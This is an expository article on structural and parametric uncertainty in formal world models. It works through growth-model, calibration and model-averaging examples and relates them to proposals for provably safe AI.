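# Structural and parametric uncertainty in formal world models

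## World models, their structure and their parameters

A formal world model is a mathematical description of how a system and its surroundings behave, precise enough that someone can prove statements about it. Engineers use such models to check that an aircraft controller stays within its limits, and some AI safety researchers want to use them to prove that an AI system's outputs will not cause harm. Parametric uncertainty is doubt about a model's numbers, such as whether a growth rate is 0.5 or 0.6 per day. Structural uncertainty is doubt about its form, such as whether it omits a variable that matters or connects the variables wrongly.

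The term "world model" also has a looser use in AI, for the internal representation that a robot or self-driving car learns in order to predict what comes next. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes this from the kind of model a safety argument needs. A predictive model may learn that poor visibility correlates with collisions, but a safety engineer has to know the effect of worsening visibility, which requires a model with explicit assumptions and causal links.

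### One culture of algae, two models

Dey, Beach and colleagues (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, fitted several models to cell counts from a laboratory culture of the marine alga *Emiliania huxleyi*. The population grows quickly, slows down and levels off. Before estimating anything, a modeller has to decide why it levels off.

The simplest answer is the logistic model:

dC/dt = rC(1 − C/K)

Here C is the density of cells, r the growth rate and K the carrying capacity, which is the density the population approaches. The fit gave a growth rate of 0.5 to 0.7 per day and a carrying capacity of 3.1 to 3.4 million cells per millilitre. The model includes the carrying capacity as a parameter and does not represent any resource whose depletion would limit growth.

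Dey and colleagues also fitted a Monod model to the same culture, in which growth depends on a nutrient N that nobody measured. In its usual form, with a death term added, it reads:

dC/dt = μCN/(N + k) − δC

dN/dt = −qμCN/(N + k)

The maximum growth rate is μ, and k is the nutrient level at which growth is half that rate, so growth saturates when nutrient is plentiful. Cells die at rate δ, and each new cell takes up an amount q of nutrient. This time the fit gave a maximum growth rate of about 0.46 per day, and the hidden nutrient ran out around day five to seven.

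Both models give a curve that rises and flattens, but their predictions differ outside the conditions of the experiment. If someone doubles the starting nutrient, the logistic model keeps the same ceiling because it has no variable for nutrient, while the Monod model, with the fitted numbers, predicts more than five million cells per millilitre. If the culture stands for some weeks, the logistic population stays on its plateau. In the Monod model, the cells keep dying with nothing left to grow on, and at a death rate of 0.04 per day their number halves about every 17 days. Someone could therefore use the logistic model to prove, with no mathematical error, that the density never passes four million, and the conclusion could still be false for the real flask.

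The Monod model may also be wrong. *Density-dependent effects are the main determinants of variation in growth dynamics* reports that a Monod model with a death term could not capture the growth and decline of the bacterial strains studied, in part because the modeled populations peaked too early. Fixing this kind of fault requires a different equation.

### The general form

Most models of systems that change over time fit one template, which Liu, Maini and Baker (2025), in *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination*, write in roughly this way:

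dx/dt = f(x, u; θ)

y = h(x; θ) + ε

The system's states are x, the experimenter controls the inputs u, and the instruments measure y, which includes some noise ε. For the algae, x contains only the cell density in the logistic model, and both the cell density and the nutrient in the Monod model. The function h returns the cell density in both models.

The structure of a model is its list of states, the functions f and h and, strictly, the assumed form of the noise. The parameters are the numbers θ that the structure leaves free, such as r and K. Calibration means estimating the parameters by comparing the model's output with observations. Whether a hidden resource exists and whether growth saturates are structural questions. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents, puts such questions before any fitting.

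Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, writes a model as a pair M = (S, θ), where S is the structure and θ the parameters. He notes that once S is fixed, θ usually follows without much ambiguity, but choosing S is harder. Statisticians routinely reported their uncertainty about θ given S, but much less often about S itself. A common practice was to search the data for one best structure and then treat it as known to be correct, which tends to make the stated error bands too narrow.

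Parametric uncertainty can also be hard to remove. If one adds a death rate δ to the logistic model, as Liu and colleagues do, the curve depends only on the combinations r − δ and K(1 − δ/r). A growth rate of 0.45, a death rate of 0.15 and a capacity of 3,900 therefore give the same population at every moment as 0.60, 0.30 and 5,200, so counting live cells for longer cannot distinguish them. Dey and colleagues solved this problem by staining the dead cells, and estimated the death rate of their algae at 0.025 to 0.050 per day. With parametric uncertainty, the modeller at least has a finite list of unknowns and can work out from the equations which measurement would help. There is no such list for structural uncertainty. As *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) points out, three exact measurements are enough to determine the three numbers of a logistic curve, but they give no reason to suppose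 that the underlying process is logistic.

### Proofs that hold relative to a model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Their framework has three components. A world model predicts how the AI system's outputs would change its surroundings. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces either a proof that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a sound bound on the probability that it fails to.

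One example is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help produce a pathogen, and the world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease. A verifier can establish that the risk from a given sequence stays below some bound if that description is right, but it does not establish whether the description is right.

In the formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A single distribution expresses ordinary probabilistic uncertainty. The model returns an unweighted set of them so that it can also express Knightian uncertainty, where the modeller lists the possibilities without saying how likely each one is. The verifier then has to check that the specification holds for every distribution in the set.

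Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety they would grant if they worked:

- Level 0: there is no world model, and assumptions about the world sit implicitly in the training data and the code.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator serves as the world model.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates causal models, and people test whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have made.
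- Level 3: human domain experts have fully audited the causal models, which a machine may have helped to write.
- Level 4: someone has formally verified the models as sound abstractions of physical law.
- Level 5: there is again no world model, because the specification has to hold in all possible worlds.

Engineers already write adequate models by hand for some aircraft and car controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people can do this unaided for an AI that acts on an economy or an ecosystem. They suggest that language models could write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is code that uses random choices to simulate the system. They place the result at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it.

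A proof is independent of the world's structure only at Level 5, and few interesting claims about harm hold in every possible world. At lower levels, the structure is a premise of the proof. A footnote in the proposal shows how this weakens the guarantee in a simple case. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps with ε at one in a thousand, this bound is about 37 percent. The value of ε cannot be derived from the proof, and past performance may be a poor guide to it when the fault is structural. The missing nutrient in the logistic model causes no visible error until somebody changes the feed, and from then on the model is always wrong.

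*Unknown Unknowns* (Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues, 2026) calls a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that generated the data, including its hidden variables and causal structure. The paper stresses that a misspecified model can still pass every available test of fit, because it produces the right observations by the wrong mechanism.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the worry that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which the verification can then take into account. The second is that every approach to AI safety rests on some assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, though an explicit assumption can still be false. The third is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself show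 that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing as a reply about trust, since people may not be able to read a model that an AI can use. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves call it dubious to presuppose a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and propose using sets of possible behaviours instead.

The British research agency ARIA funds a programme along these lines. ARIA planned a technical area in which frontier AI would help domain experts build mathematical models, but has since cancelled it and moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof, because AI had progressed faster than it expected. In the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, as revised in May 2026, programme director Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which humans will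 have to audit carefully. For fields with uncertain causal structure, such as epidemiology and climate modelling, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency, a considerably weaker goal than correctness.

### Structure as one more parameter

The line between structure and parameters depends on how one writes the model down. Consider the Richards growth model, which *Mathematical modelling and uncertainty quantification for analysis of biphasic coral reef recovery* (2024) applies to the regrowth of coral:

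dC/dt = (r/γ)C(1 − (C/K)^γ)

With γ = 1, the Richards model is the logistic model. As γ approaches zero, it becomes the Gompertz model, another standard growth curve, in which growth is fastest at about 37 percent of capacity instead of 50 percent. Choosing between logistic and Gompertz growth is a structural question for a biologist who treats them as separate models, but a parametric one for a biologist who starts from the Richards model and estimates γ.

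Structural uncertainty can also be treated as parametric when the models have no formula in common. The modeler adds an indicator s, with s = 1 for the logistic model and s = 2 for the Monod model, and treats it as another unknown parameter. *Model Structural Inference using Local Dynamic Operators* (2018) recommends a similar approach, but with continuous parameters, on the grounds that the tools for parametric uncertainty are far better developed.

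Bayes' rule is the usual tool. It starts from a prior, the probability that each possibility has before the data come in. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if that possibility is true. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that everything sums to one, gives the posterior, the probability after the data:

posterior = prior × likelihood / probability of the data

Suppose the logistic and Monod models each have a prior of 0.5, and a new culture grown on half the nutrient levels off below two million cells. Suppose also that this outcome had a probability of 0.1 under the logistic model and 0.8 under the Monod model. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding probability gives 0.05 and 0.40, so the Monod model's posterior is 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89. The same rule applies to parameters. For another alga, *Phaeocystis globosa*, Dey and colleagues could estimate only the net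 growth rate, about 0.3 per day, from the cell counts alone. When they added a prior on the death rate, taken from the literature, their estimate of the growth rate before subtracting deaths rose to between 0.4 and 0.8 per day.

The update about structure is weak, though, in that it compares only the models on the list. Suppose the two models had given the result probabilities of 0.001 and 0.008. Both would have predicted the result poorly, which might suggest that something else, perhaps a virus, was killing the cells. The Monod model's posterior would still be 0.89. A structure that is not on the list has a prior of zero, so its posterior is zero whatever the result.

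Draper shows that listing every possible structure is unworkable even for ten yes-or-no observations. A fully general model has to assign a probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences, which leaves 1,023 free parameters. The standard assumption that the observations are independent, with the same chance of a "yes", reduces this to one. Ten data points are too few for a sensible choice within a space of about a thousand dimensions, and each further observation roughly doubles the number of dimensions. Draper concludes that the prior must be zero over most of the space of models. His compromise is to start from one plausible structure and expand it, using the context or the data to choose the directions.

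The choice of family matters even when functions from different families look alike. Adamson and Morozov (2020), in *Identifying the sources of structural sensitivity in partially specified biological models*, study ecological models in which the exact form of some function, such as a predator's feeding rate, is uncertain. Varying the parameters of one formula covers only a finite-dimensional subset of the infinitely many biologically acceptable functions. A model's prediction can be robust to every change within that subset and still change when a similar function from outside it replaces the chosen one. They measure this sensitivity for the stability of an equilibrium. If a share p of the acceptable functions makes the equilibrium stable, the degree of sensitivity is 4p(1 − p), which is zero when all the functions give the same result and one when they split evenly.

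### Who supplies the family?

The indicator turns structure into a parameter only after someone or something has supplied the family of structures. There are two opposed expectations about this.

On one view, expert judgment is irreplaceable in choosing a model's structure. Data cannot support a variable that nobody thought to include, and thinking of one takes knowledge of the subject. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues give the physicist the role of finding a new hypothesis when a model fails, and they describe a fully automated pipeline, with language models in that role, as still very speculative. In the ten-step workflow of Dey and colleagues, too, software draws the samples from the posterior, but the user chooses the dynamic model at step two. Their primer leaves quantitative methods of model comparison to other texts.

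The opposite expectation is that a search over programs can automate the choice of structure too. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes scientific discovery as a search in which each candidate is a program that a language model can read and revise and a machine can run and score. In *automodel*, Virgolin, Desmond and colleagues (2026) observe that older search methods needed a person to specify the structural choices in advance. A coding agent can instead use knowledge of the field to rewrite the model, refit its parameters and try again.

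The disagreement is partly about what such a search still needs from outside. In the workflow of Virgolin and colleagues, the researcher and the agent settle beforehand which properties a model may have, how to score it and what will count as a final check. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) illustrates why these choices could matter. In a simulated zebrafish, a search guided by a language model found models that beat the existing baselines by almost a factor of ten, but they failed to generalize to new stimuli. Models from a search under structural constraints did generalize. This can be read as a success for mechanized search or as a sign that the result depended largely on the choice of constraints. It leaves open whether an agent could have chosen the constraints itself.

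If someone wants to rely on a proof about a world model, it matters how mechanical parameter fitting has become, and whether the choice of structure is where high-level scientific judgment is still needed. It may be possible to avoid choosing a single structure by keeping several and averaging their predictions, running them side by side as an ensemble, or bounding the probability of harm over many theories at once. How well this handles structural uncertainty depends a good deal on whether at least one of the structures is adequate.

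## What happens when parameters are fitted to a model of the wrong form

Once someone has settled a model's structure, software can do most of the parameter estimation. The standard method is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which produces a long list of parameter values distributed according to the posterior. In the simplest version, the program starts from some value of θ, proposes a nearby value at random, and scores both by multiplying the prior by the likelihood. If the proposed value scores higher, the program moves to it. If it scores, say, a third as high, the program moves with probability one third and otherwise stays. After many thousands of steps, the share of steps spent in any range of values approximates the posterior probability of that range. Only the ratio of the two scores matters, so the program doesn't have to compute the probability of the data, which is usually the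 hard part of Bayes' rule.

MCMC needs a formula for the likelihood, and many simulators have none. An epidemic simulator with random contacts between people can generate outbreaks, but nobody can write down the probability of one particular outbreak. Simulation-based inference works without the formula. It draws parameter values from the prior, runs the simulator at each of them, and uses the results to estimate which values tend to go with which data. Early versions kept the values whose simulated data came close to the real data. Newer ones train a neural network on pairs of parameter values and simulated data.

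Slow simulators are another obstacle. Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics*, write that one run of a biomechanical model can take hours, days or weeks, while reliable estimates of uncertainty typically need thousands to millions of runs. Modellers therefore run the simulator a manageable number of times and fit a fast approximation, called a surrogate, to the results.

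Software can now do much of this. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) lists general-purpose tools, such as Stan and PyMC, that run MCMC on a model the user writes down. *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (Schenk and Romero, 2026) presents a Python library with default settings and diagnostic plots, meant for engineers with little training in Bayesian statistics. The user still has to choose priors, scale the parameters sensibly, check that the sampler has converged and decide whether the model is slow enough to need a surrogate. By far the hardest decision is whether the model is wrong enough to need a term for its own error.

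### When the form is right

If the structure is correct, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes what the posterior looks like once there are plenty of data. With a single parameter and n independent observations, it is approximately

θ | data ~ Normal(θ̂, 1/(nI))

Here θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable, and I is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood of a typical observation falls as θ moves away from the truth. The posterior concentrates around the true value, and its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many observations halve the width. The prior stops mattering as long as it gave some probability to values near the truth. An interval holding 95 percent of the posterior also contains the true value in about 95 percent of repeated experiments, which is what most people take an error bar to mean.

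The theorem applies only if the data can identify the parameter, which rules out estimating separate growth and death rates from live cell counts alone. Classical proofs also need technical smoothness assumptions. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proves versions without them for models whose log-likelihood is a concave function of the parameter and so has no separate peaks. In practice, the most important condition is that the model has the right form.

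### When the form is wrong

With a wrong form there may be no true value for the posterior to find. It still settles somewhere, and to say where requires a measure of distance between a model and reality. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a model Pθ from the true process P* is

K(P*, Pθ) = average of log[p*(y)/pθ(y)] over data y that the true process generates

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a model from the truth is zero when the model gives every outcome its true probability and positive otherwise. Suppose each day has an independent 50 percent chance of rain, but a model puts the chance at 25 percent. The divergence is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.25) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.75), or about 0.14. Evidence against the model builds up at this average rate per day. After 100 days, a typical weather record is about e^14.4, or 1.8 million, times as probable under the truth as under the model.

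Now suppose the only candidate values are 25 percent and 20 percent. The divergence of the second is about 0.22, so the evidence for 25 percent over 20 percent grows by about 0.08 per day. After 100 days, half of them wet, the record is about 2,800 times more probable under 25 percent than under 20 percent. If the two values were equally probable at the start, the posterior probability of 25 percent is above 99.9 percent. It is this high even though both values are badly wrong, because the posterior only compares the candidates, as with the two algae models.

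The same thing happens with a continuous parameter. Berk studied the case of a wrong model in 1966, and Kleijn and van der Vaart showed in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) that, for a broad class of models, the posterior gathers near the points that minimize the divergence. In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012), they proved that the posterior of a wrong parametric model is also approximately normal. It narrows as data come in, as it does for a correct model, but around the value that minimizes the divergence. The same arithmetic applies to the posterior weights of several wrong models.

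The width of the posterior can be wrong too. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) explains that the posterior's spread under a wrong model need not match the real variability of the estimate, so a 95 percent interval could contain the right value arbitrarily more or less often than 95 percent of the time. This can happen even when the model gets the quantity of interest right on average. Suppose a laboratory takes 100 readings in ten batches, and a drifting instrument gives every reading in a batch the same error. A model that treats the 100 errors as independent still estimates the mean without bias, but its error bar is about three times too narrow, and its 95 percent interval contains the true mean less than half of the time. One remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power below one, which widens the posterior. This can correct the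 width, but the posterior stays centred on the parameter value that brings the wrong model closest to the truth.

A different or more exact algorithm does not help either. Variational inference is a faster alternative to MCMC that fits a simple distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it. *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* (Wang and Blei, 2019) proved that this fitted distribution centres on the same divergence-minimizing value.

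### The simple machine

How far the nearest value lies from the truth depends on the case, and an artificial example is the easiest way to see it. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, analysed an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. In lecture slides on the same example, O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives its true output as

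ζ(x) = 0.65x/(1 + x/20)

The analyst's model is a straight line, θx, plus measurement noise. The parameter θ is the rate at which the machine converts effort into work when there are no losses. The real machine approaches this rate, 0.65, at very low effort. As effort rises, friction and other losses, which the model leaves out, reduce the actual rate to 0.54 at an effort of 4 and 0.50 at an effort of 6.

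When the noise is normal with a fixed variance σ², the divergence between the machine and the line is the average of (ζ(x) − θx)²/(2σ²). The nearest line is therefore the one that least squares picks out:

θ† = ∫ xζ(x) dx / ∫ x² dx

This is an average of the machine's actual conversion rates in which a point at effort x has weight x², so the high-effort points, where losses are largest, count most. For data spread evenly between 0.1 and 4, it comes to about 0.565. O'Hagan reports the following posterior means, with standard deviations in brackets, for samples spread over different ranges of effort:

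| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the estimate hardly changes as data are added, but the confidence in it grows. The true value is three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations and more than six with 91. Taken at face value, the posterior from 91 observations puts the odds against an efficiency of 0.65 or more at tens of billions to one. In the first column, the estimate from 31 observations happens to be almost exactly right, at 0.656, but 60 more observations move it away from the true value.

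The error carries over to predictions. At an effort of 6, the machine delivers 3.0 units of work, but the line fitted to unlimited data from 0.1 to 4 predicts 3.4. A safety requirement might call for at least 3.2 units at that effort. The 91-observation posterior gives a predicted mean output of 3.43 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so the probability of falling short appears to be below one in a thousand. A verifier could check that figure and find no mistake in it, even though the machine falls short every time.

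Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including uncertainty in the world model. This helps here only if the uncertainty covers the shape of the curve, because a posterior over θ includes only straight lines.

O'Hagan's second example shows that the parameters and the predictions of a wrong model need not go wrong together. An object sits in a hot medium that is itself cooling, so the object warms up and then cools down. The model for its temperature at time t is θ₁t·exp(−θ₂t), while the true curve is 10t(1 + t²/10)^(−1.5). The parameter θ₁ is the initial heating rate, which is truly 10. O'Hagan fitted the model to 91 observations over each of three periods:

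| | Time 0.1 to 1 | Time 0.2 to 2 | Time 0.4 to 4 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial heating rate θ₁ | 10.57 (0.11) | 11.11 (0.13) | 12.77 (0.19) | 10 |
| Cooling parameter θ₂ | 0.159 (0.049) | 0.237 (0.023) | 0.401 (0.033) | 0.413 |
| Time of peak | 5.00 (0.47) | 3.61 (0.13) | 2.52 (0.04) | 2.24 |
| Peak temperature | 19.42 (1.55) | 14.75 (0.38) | 11.85 (0.08) | 12.17 |

Observations over a longer period improve the prediction of the peak because they now include it, though the predicted peak is still four standard deviations too low. The estimate of the heating rate gets worse, ending up more than 14 standard deviations from the true value. The model has only two parameters to fit a curve it cannot reproduce, so a better fit around the peak makes it less accurate at the start. Someone who checked the model only by its predictions over the observed period could believe both the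 predictions and the heating rate.

### A term for the model's own error

The standard remedy is to put the error into the equation. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a method that tries to correct for whatever mismatch remains between a model and the observations at even the best-fitting parameter values. They illustrated it with data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia. In the notation of the simple machine, each observation z becomes

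z = θx + δ(x) + ε

The new term δ(x) is the model discrepancy, the difference between reality and the model's output at effort x. Unlike the noise ε, it is systematic, so repeating a measurement at the same effort gives the same δ.

Nobody knows the function δ, so it needs a prior over functions. The usual choice is a Gaussian process. Collins and colleagues define this as a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Two ingredients determine it, a mean function and a covariance function, which says how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. A common covariance function is

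k(x, x′) = s²·exp(−(x − x′)²/ℓ²)

The number s sets the typical size of the discrepancy δ, and ℓ sets the distance over which it changes. Values of δ are similar at nearby inputs and nearly independent at inputs much farther apart than ℓ. Modelers usually set the mean to zero because they have no reason to expect an error in one direction.

The method has a flaw that more data cannot cure. For any θ at all, there is a discrepancy that reproduces reality perfectly, namely δ(x) = ζ(x) − θx. Here are three such pairs for the simple machine:

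| θ | δ at effort 1.5 | δ at effort 4 | δ at effort 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | −0.07 | −0.43 | −0.90 |
| 0.565 | +0.06 | −0.09 | −0.39 |
| 0.50 | +0.16 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Each row adds up to the same outputs, 0.91, 2.17 and 3.00. With unlimited observations, an analyst would learn the machine's true curve exactly over the observed range, but the data would still give no reason to prefer one row to another. Statisticians say that θ and δ are confounded, so separating them depends on the prior.

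A vague prior on δ does this badly. When Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan gave δ a zero-mean Gaussian process prior with no further information, the posterior for θ became much wider and stopped narrowing with more data, but according to O'Hagan's slides it still missed the true value of 0.65. In the table, the discrepancy at θ = 0.565 stays close to zero over the observed range and changes sign within it, while at the true value it is always negative and grows steadily in size. A prior centred on zero tends to favour the first kind of function, which may be why the posterior missed the true value.

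The term does improve prediction inside the range of the data. At an effort of 1.5, the prediction is sound and gets better as observations accumulate, because the data determine the sum θx + δ(x) well even though they don't determine θ and δ(x) well separately.

The gain disappears outside the range of the data, as the Gaussian process returns to its mean of zero and the prediction falls back on the calibrated straight line. The uncertainty band is wider than before, and O'Hagan finds it adequate at an effort of 6 but increasingly poor beyond that. At an effort of 20, for example, the machine delivers 6.5 units of work, but a line with a slope of 0.565 predicts 11.3.

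### What one has to know about the error

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan then gave the discrepancy a more informed prior. They imposed four conditions on it:

- δ(0) = 0, since a machine that receives no effort does no work.
- δ′(0) = 0, meaning that the losses are negligible at very low effort.
- δ′(0.5) < 0 and δ′(1.5) < 0, because losses increase with effort.

The condition δ′(0) = 0 does the most to separate θ from δ. The real process has a slope of θ + δ′(0) at zero effort, so under this condition θ must equal that slope, which is 0.65. The last two conditions rule out discrepancies that rise where friction should make them fall. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan report that they recovered the true parameter only with realistic priors of this kind.

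The method succeeds here, but it required the analyst to know something about friction. Someone who knows that losses start at zero and increase with effort already knows much of what the straight line left out, and could nearly write down a better model. The analyst still has to make a structural choice, now through the prior. The four conditions also apply at efforts of 1.5 and below, so they provide little information about what happens at 6. O'Hagan thinks extrapolation requires still better knowledge of the discrepancy, beyond the range of the calibration data, which he calls seriously challenging.

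Another way to separate θ from δ is to define θ more carefully. Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, argues that the predominant method leaves the parameter undefined, which makes its posterior broader than it should be. His remedy is a prior under which the discrepancy is orthogonal to the gradient of the model with respect to its parameters. For the simple machine that gradient is x, so the condition, taken over the observed range, is

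∫ xδ(x) dx = 0

Only the least-squares value of θ, about 0.565, satisfies it. The parameter is now well defined and the data can determine it, but θ no longer represents efficiency without losses.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the parameter is for. O'Hagan distinguishes physical parameters, whose true values people want to know, from tuning parameters, which exist only to make the model fit. For a tuning parameter, 0.565 is a sensible value. An engineer who wants to use the number for a different machine, or for a better-lubricated version of this one, needs 0.65.

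Calibration research in 2026 still treats the confounding as a basic limit. Van Beek, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration*, call calibration under a wrong model inherently ill-posed without further assumptions. They calibrate on several outputs at once. If someone measured the simple machine's heat output as well as its work, a wrong θ would usually need a compensating error in both, and the second measurement helps if the prior makes one of those errors implausible. In the paper's controlled numerical experiments, extra outputs further constrained the parameters. Modelling each output's noise separately could reduce overconfidence but did not necessarily bring the estimates closer to the right values.

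This reduces the confounding but doesn't remove it. For any θ, there is still a set of discrepancies, one per output, that matches all the data, so the improvement comes from assumptions about how the discrepancies are related. Van Beek and colleagues also propose the Fisher information as a diagnostic for how strongly the data constrain each parameter. It takes little computation, and they try it on a model of a lithium-ion battery. It can identify parameters that the data barely constrain, but a strongly constrained parameter can still be wrong, as θ is in the simple machine without a discrepancy term, even though 91 observations constrain it very well.

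Schenk and Romero's library offers four types of calibration, with or without a surrogate and with or without a discrepancy term, δ. They recommend including δ when the user wants to know whether the model is adequate. Including it is easy and may be enough for interpolation. But if the user cares about the physical parameters, the prior on δ needs the kind of thought that went into Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan's four conditions.

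### From invented machines to real systems

O'Hagan says the problem is completely general, since all models are wrong and complex ones only make it harder to see what is going wrong. The theorems mostly support him, since they hold for any model that meets their technical conditions, so the drift toward a confident wrong value is not limited to straight lines. But they describe what happens as data become plentiful, and they do not quantify how far the nearest value is from the truth in any given application. For a model that is only slightly wrong, the distance may be too small to matter.

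Simulations with a known truth give such a figure, but only for the truth that somebody chose. The discrepancy in the simple machine is smooth, never changes sign and grows with effort, and four short conditions were enough to account for it. The error in a model of an ecosystem is probably not so simple.

In a real system, a parameter may have no true value to recover. In the heating example, the object's cooling is not exponential, so the cooling parameter θ₂ has no exact physical counterpart. O'Hagan defined its true value as 0.413, from the slope of the logarithm of the curve at its point of inflection. This definition is reasonable, but another would have given a different value, and therefore a different estimate of the error in the fitted parameter.

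With real data, an analyst can partly check whether the model has the wrong form. A physical constant should not depend on where it is measured, so the analyst can fit the model to separate ranges and compare the estimates. In the simple machine with 91 observations in each range, the estimates from low and high effort are 0.611 and 0.528, nearly four standard deviations apart, which is a clear sign of a problem with the model. With 11 observations in each range, the estimates are 0.549 and 0.533, which look compatible. The check therefore needs a fair amount of data, including data from high effort, which the analyst lacks when extrapolating to high effort.

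One can also experiment on the model itself. *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) divides discrepancy into internal and external parts, of which such experiments can assess only the internal. The modeller perturbs the simplifying assumptions, for instance by letting a constant parameter drift over time, adding a little noise to the state at every step or solving the equations more finely. The bias and spread of the outputs across these runs then become part of the stated uncertainty. For the logistic model of the algae, one could let the carrying capacity vary and see how much the predicted density changes. Much of this can be automated, but the modeller has to decide which assumptions to perturb and by how much.

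External discrepancy includes processes the modeller knowingly left out and processes nobody has thought of. The unmeasured nutrient in the algae culture is an example of the second kind if nobody suspects it, as is an unknown feedback in a climate model. Goldstein and colleagues handle external discrepancy by imagining an improved version of the simulator and judging how its behaviour might differ from the current one's.

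They also describe history matching, a more cautious alternative to calibration for cases where no single best parameter value exists. The modeller keeps every value whose output comes acceptably close to the observations, given all the known sources of uncertainty, and rules out the rest. The result is an unweighted set of values, which resembles the Knightian sets in Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a world model. How well the method works depends on the allowance for discrepancy. Goldstein and colleagues mention adding, say, a 10 percent error to everything as a crude option that is far better than nothing. For the simple machine, with precise data on efforts up to 4, a 10 percent allowance keeps only values of θ between about 0.58 and 0.60, which excludes the true value of 0.65. Keeping the true value requires an allowance of at least 20 percent, because at an effort of 4 a line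 with the correct efficiency overstates the machine's output by exactly 20 percent.

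## How models are averaged, and what the averaging assumes

History matching keeps many parameter values but stays within one structure. Model averaging keeps several structures, fits each of them separately and gives each a weight. In Bayesian model averaging (BMA), the weights are the models' posterior probabilities. For a quantity Δ that someone wants to predict from data y, the formula is

p(Δ | y) = Σₖ p(Δ | Mₖ, y) · p(Mₖ | y)

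The first factor is the prediction of model Mₖ after calibration, and the second is that model's posterior probability. In the algae example, the Monod model had a posterior probability of 0.89, so BMA gives its forecast for a culture with double the nutrient a weight of 0.89 and the logistic model's forecast a weight of 0.11.

### The marginal likelihood

A model's posterior probability comes from Bayes' rule, with the marginal likelihood taking the place of the likelihood:

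p(Mₖ | y) ∝ p(Mₖ) · p(y | Mₖ)

p(y | Mₖ) = ∫ p(y | θ, Mₖ) p(θ | Mₖ) dθ

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data, averaged over the model's prior for its parameters. Comparing models by their best-fitting parameter values instead would never favour a simple model over a more flexible one that contains it. The marginal likelihood can, because a flexible model spreads its probability over many possible data sets, leaving less for each.

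Suppose a coin is fair in one model, while in another its chance of heads could be anything from zero to one, with all values equally likely. A particular sequence of ten tosses with five heads has a probability of 1/1,024 under the fair-coin model and 1/2,772 under the flexible one. The data therefore favour the fair-coin model by 2.7 to one, although the flexible model includes a fair coin as a special case. A particular sequence with nine heads has a probability of 1/110 under the flexible model and still 1/1,024 under the fair-coin model, so the data favour the flexible model by about nine to one.

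This penalty doesn't require counting parameters, but its size depends on the width of the prior. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, describe a parameter that has a normal prior of scale 10 and that the data place between −1 and 1. Widening the prior to a scale of 100 hardly affects the estimate, but it divides the model's posterior probability by about ten. Although a vague prior is usually a harmless way to express ignorance within one model, it can decide a comparison between models.

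### When the true model is on the list

BMA has a strong justification when the list of models contains the one that generated the data. In that case, no other forecast from the same data has a lower average squared error. The average is over many imagined rounds in which a computer picks a model at random according to the prior probabilities, draws that model's parameters from their prior, and then generates data. Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024), in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators*, credit Clyde and Iversen with this result. Under the same condition, the posterior probability of the model that generated the data also approaches one as data accumulate.

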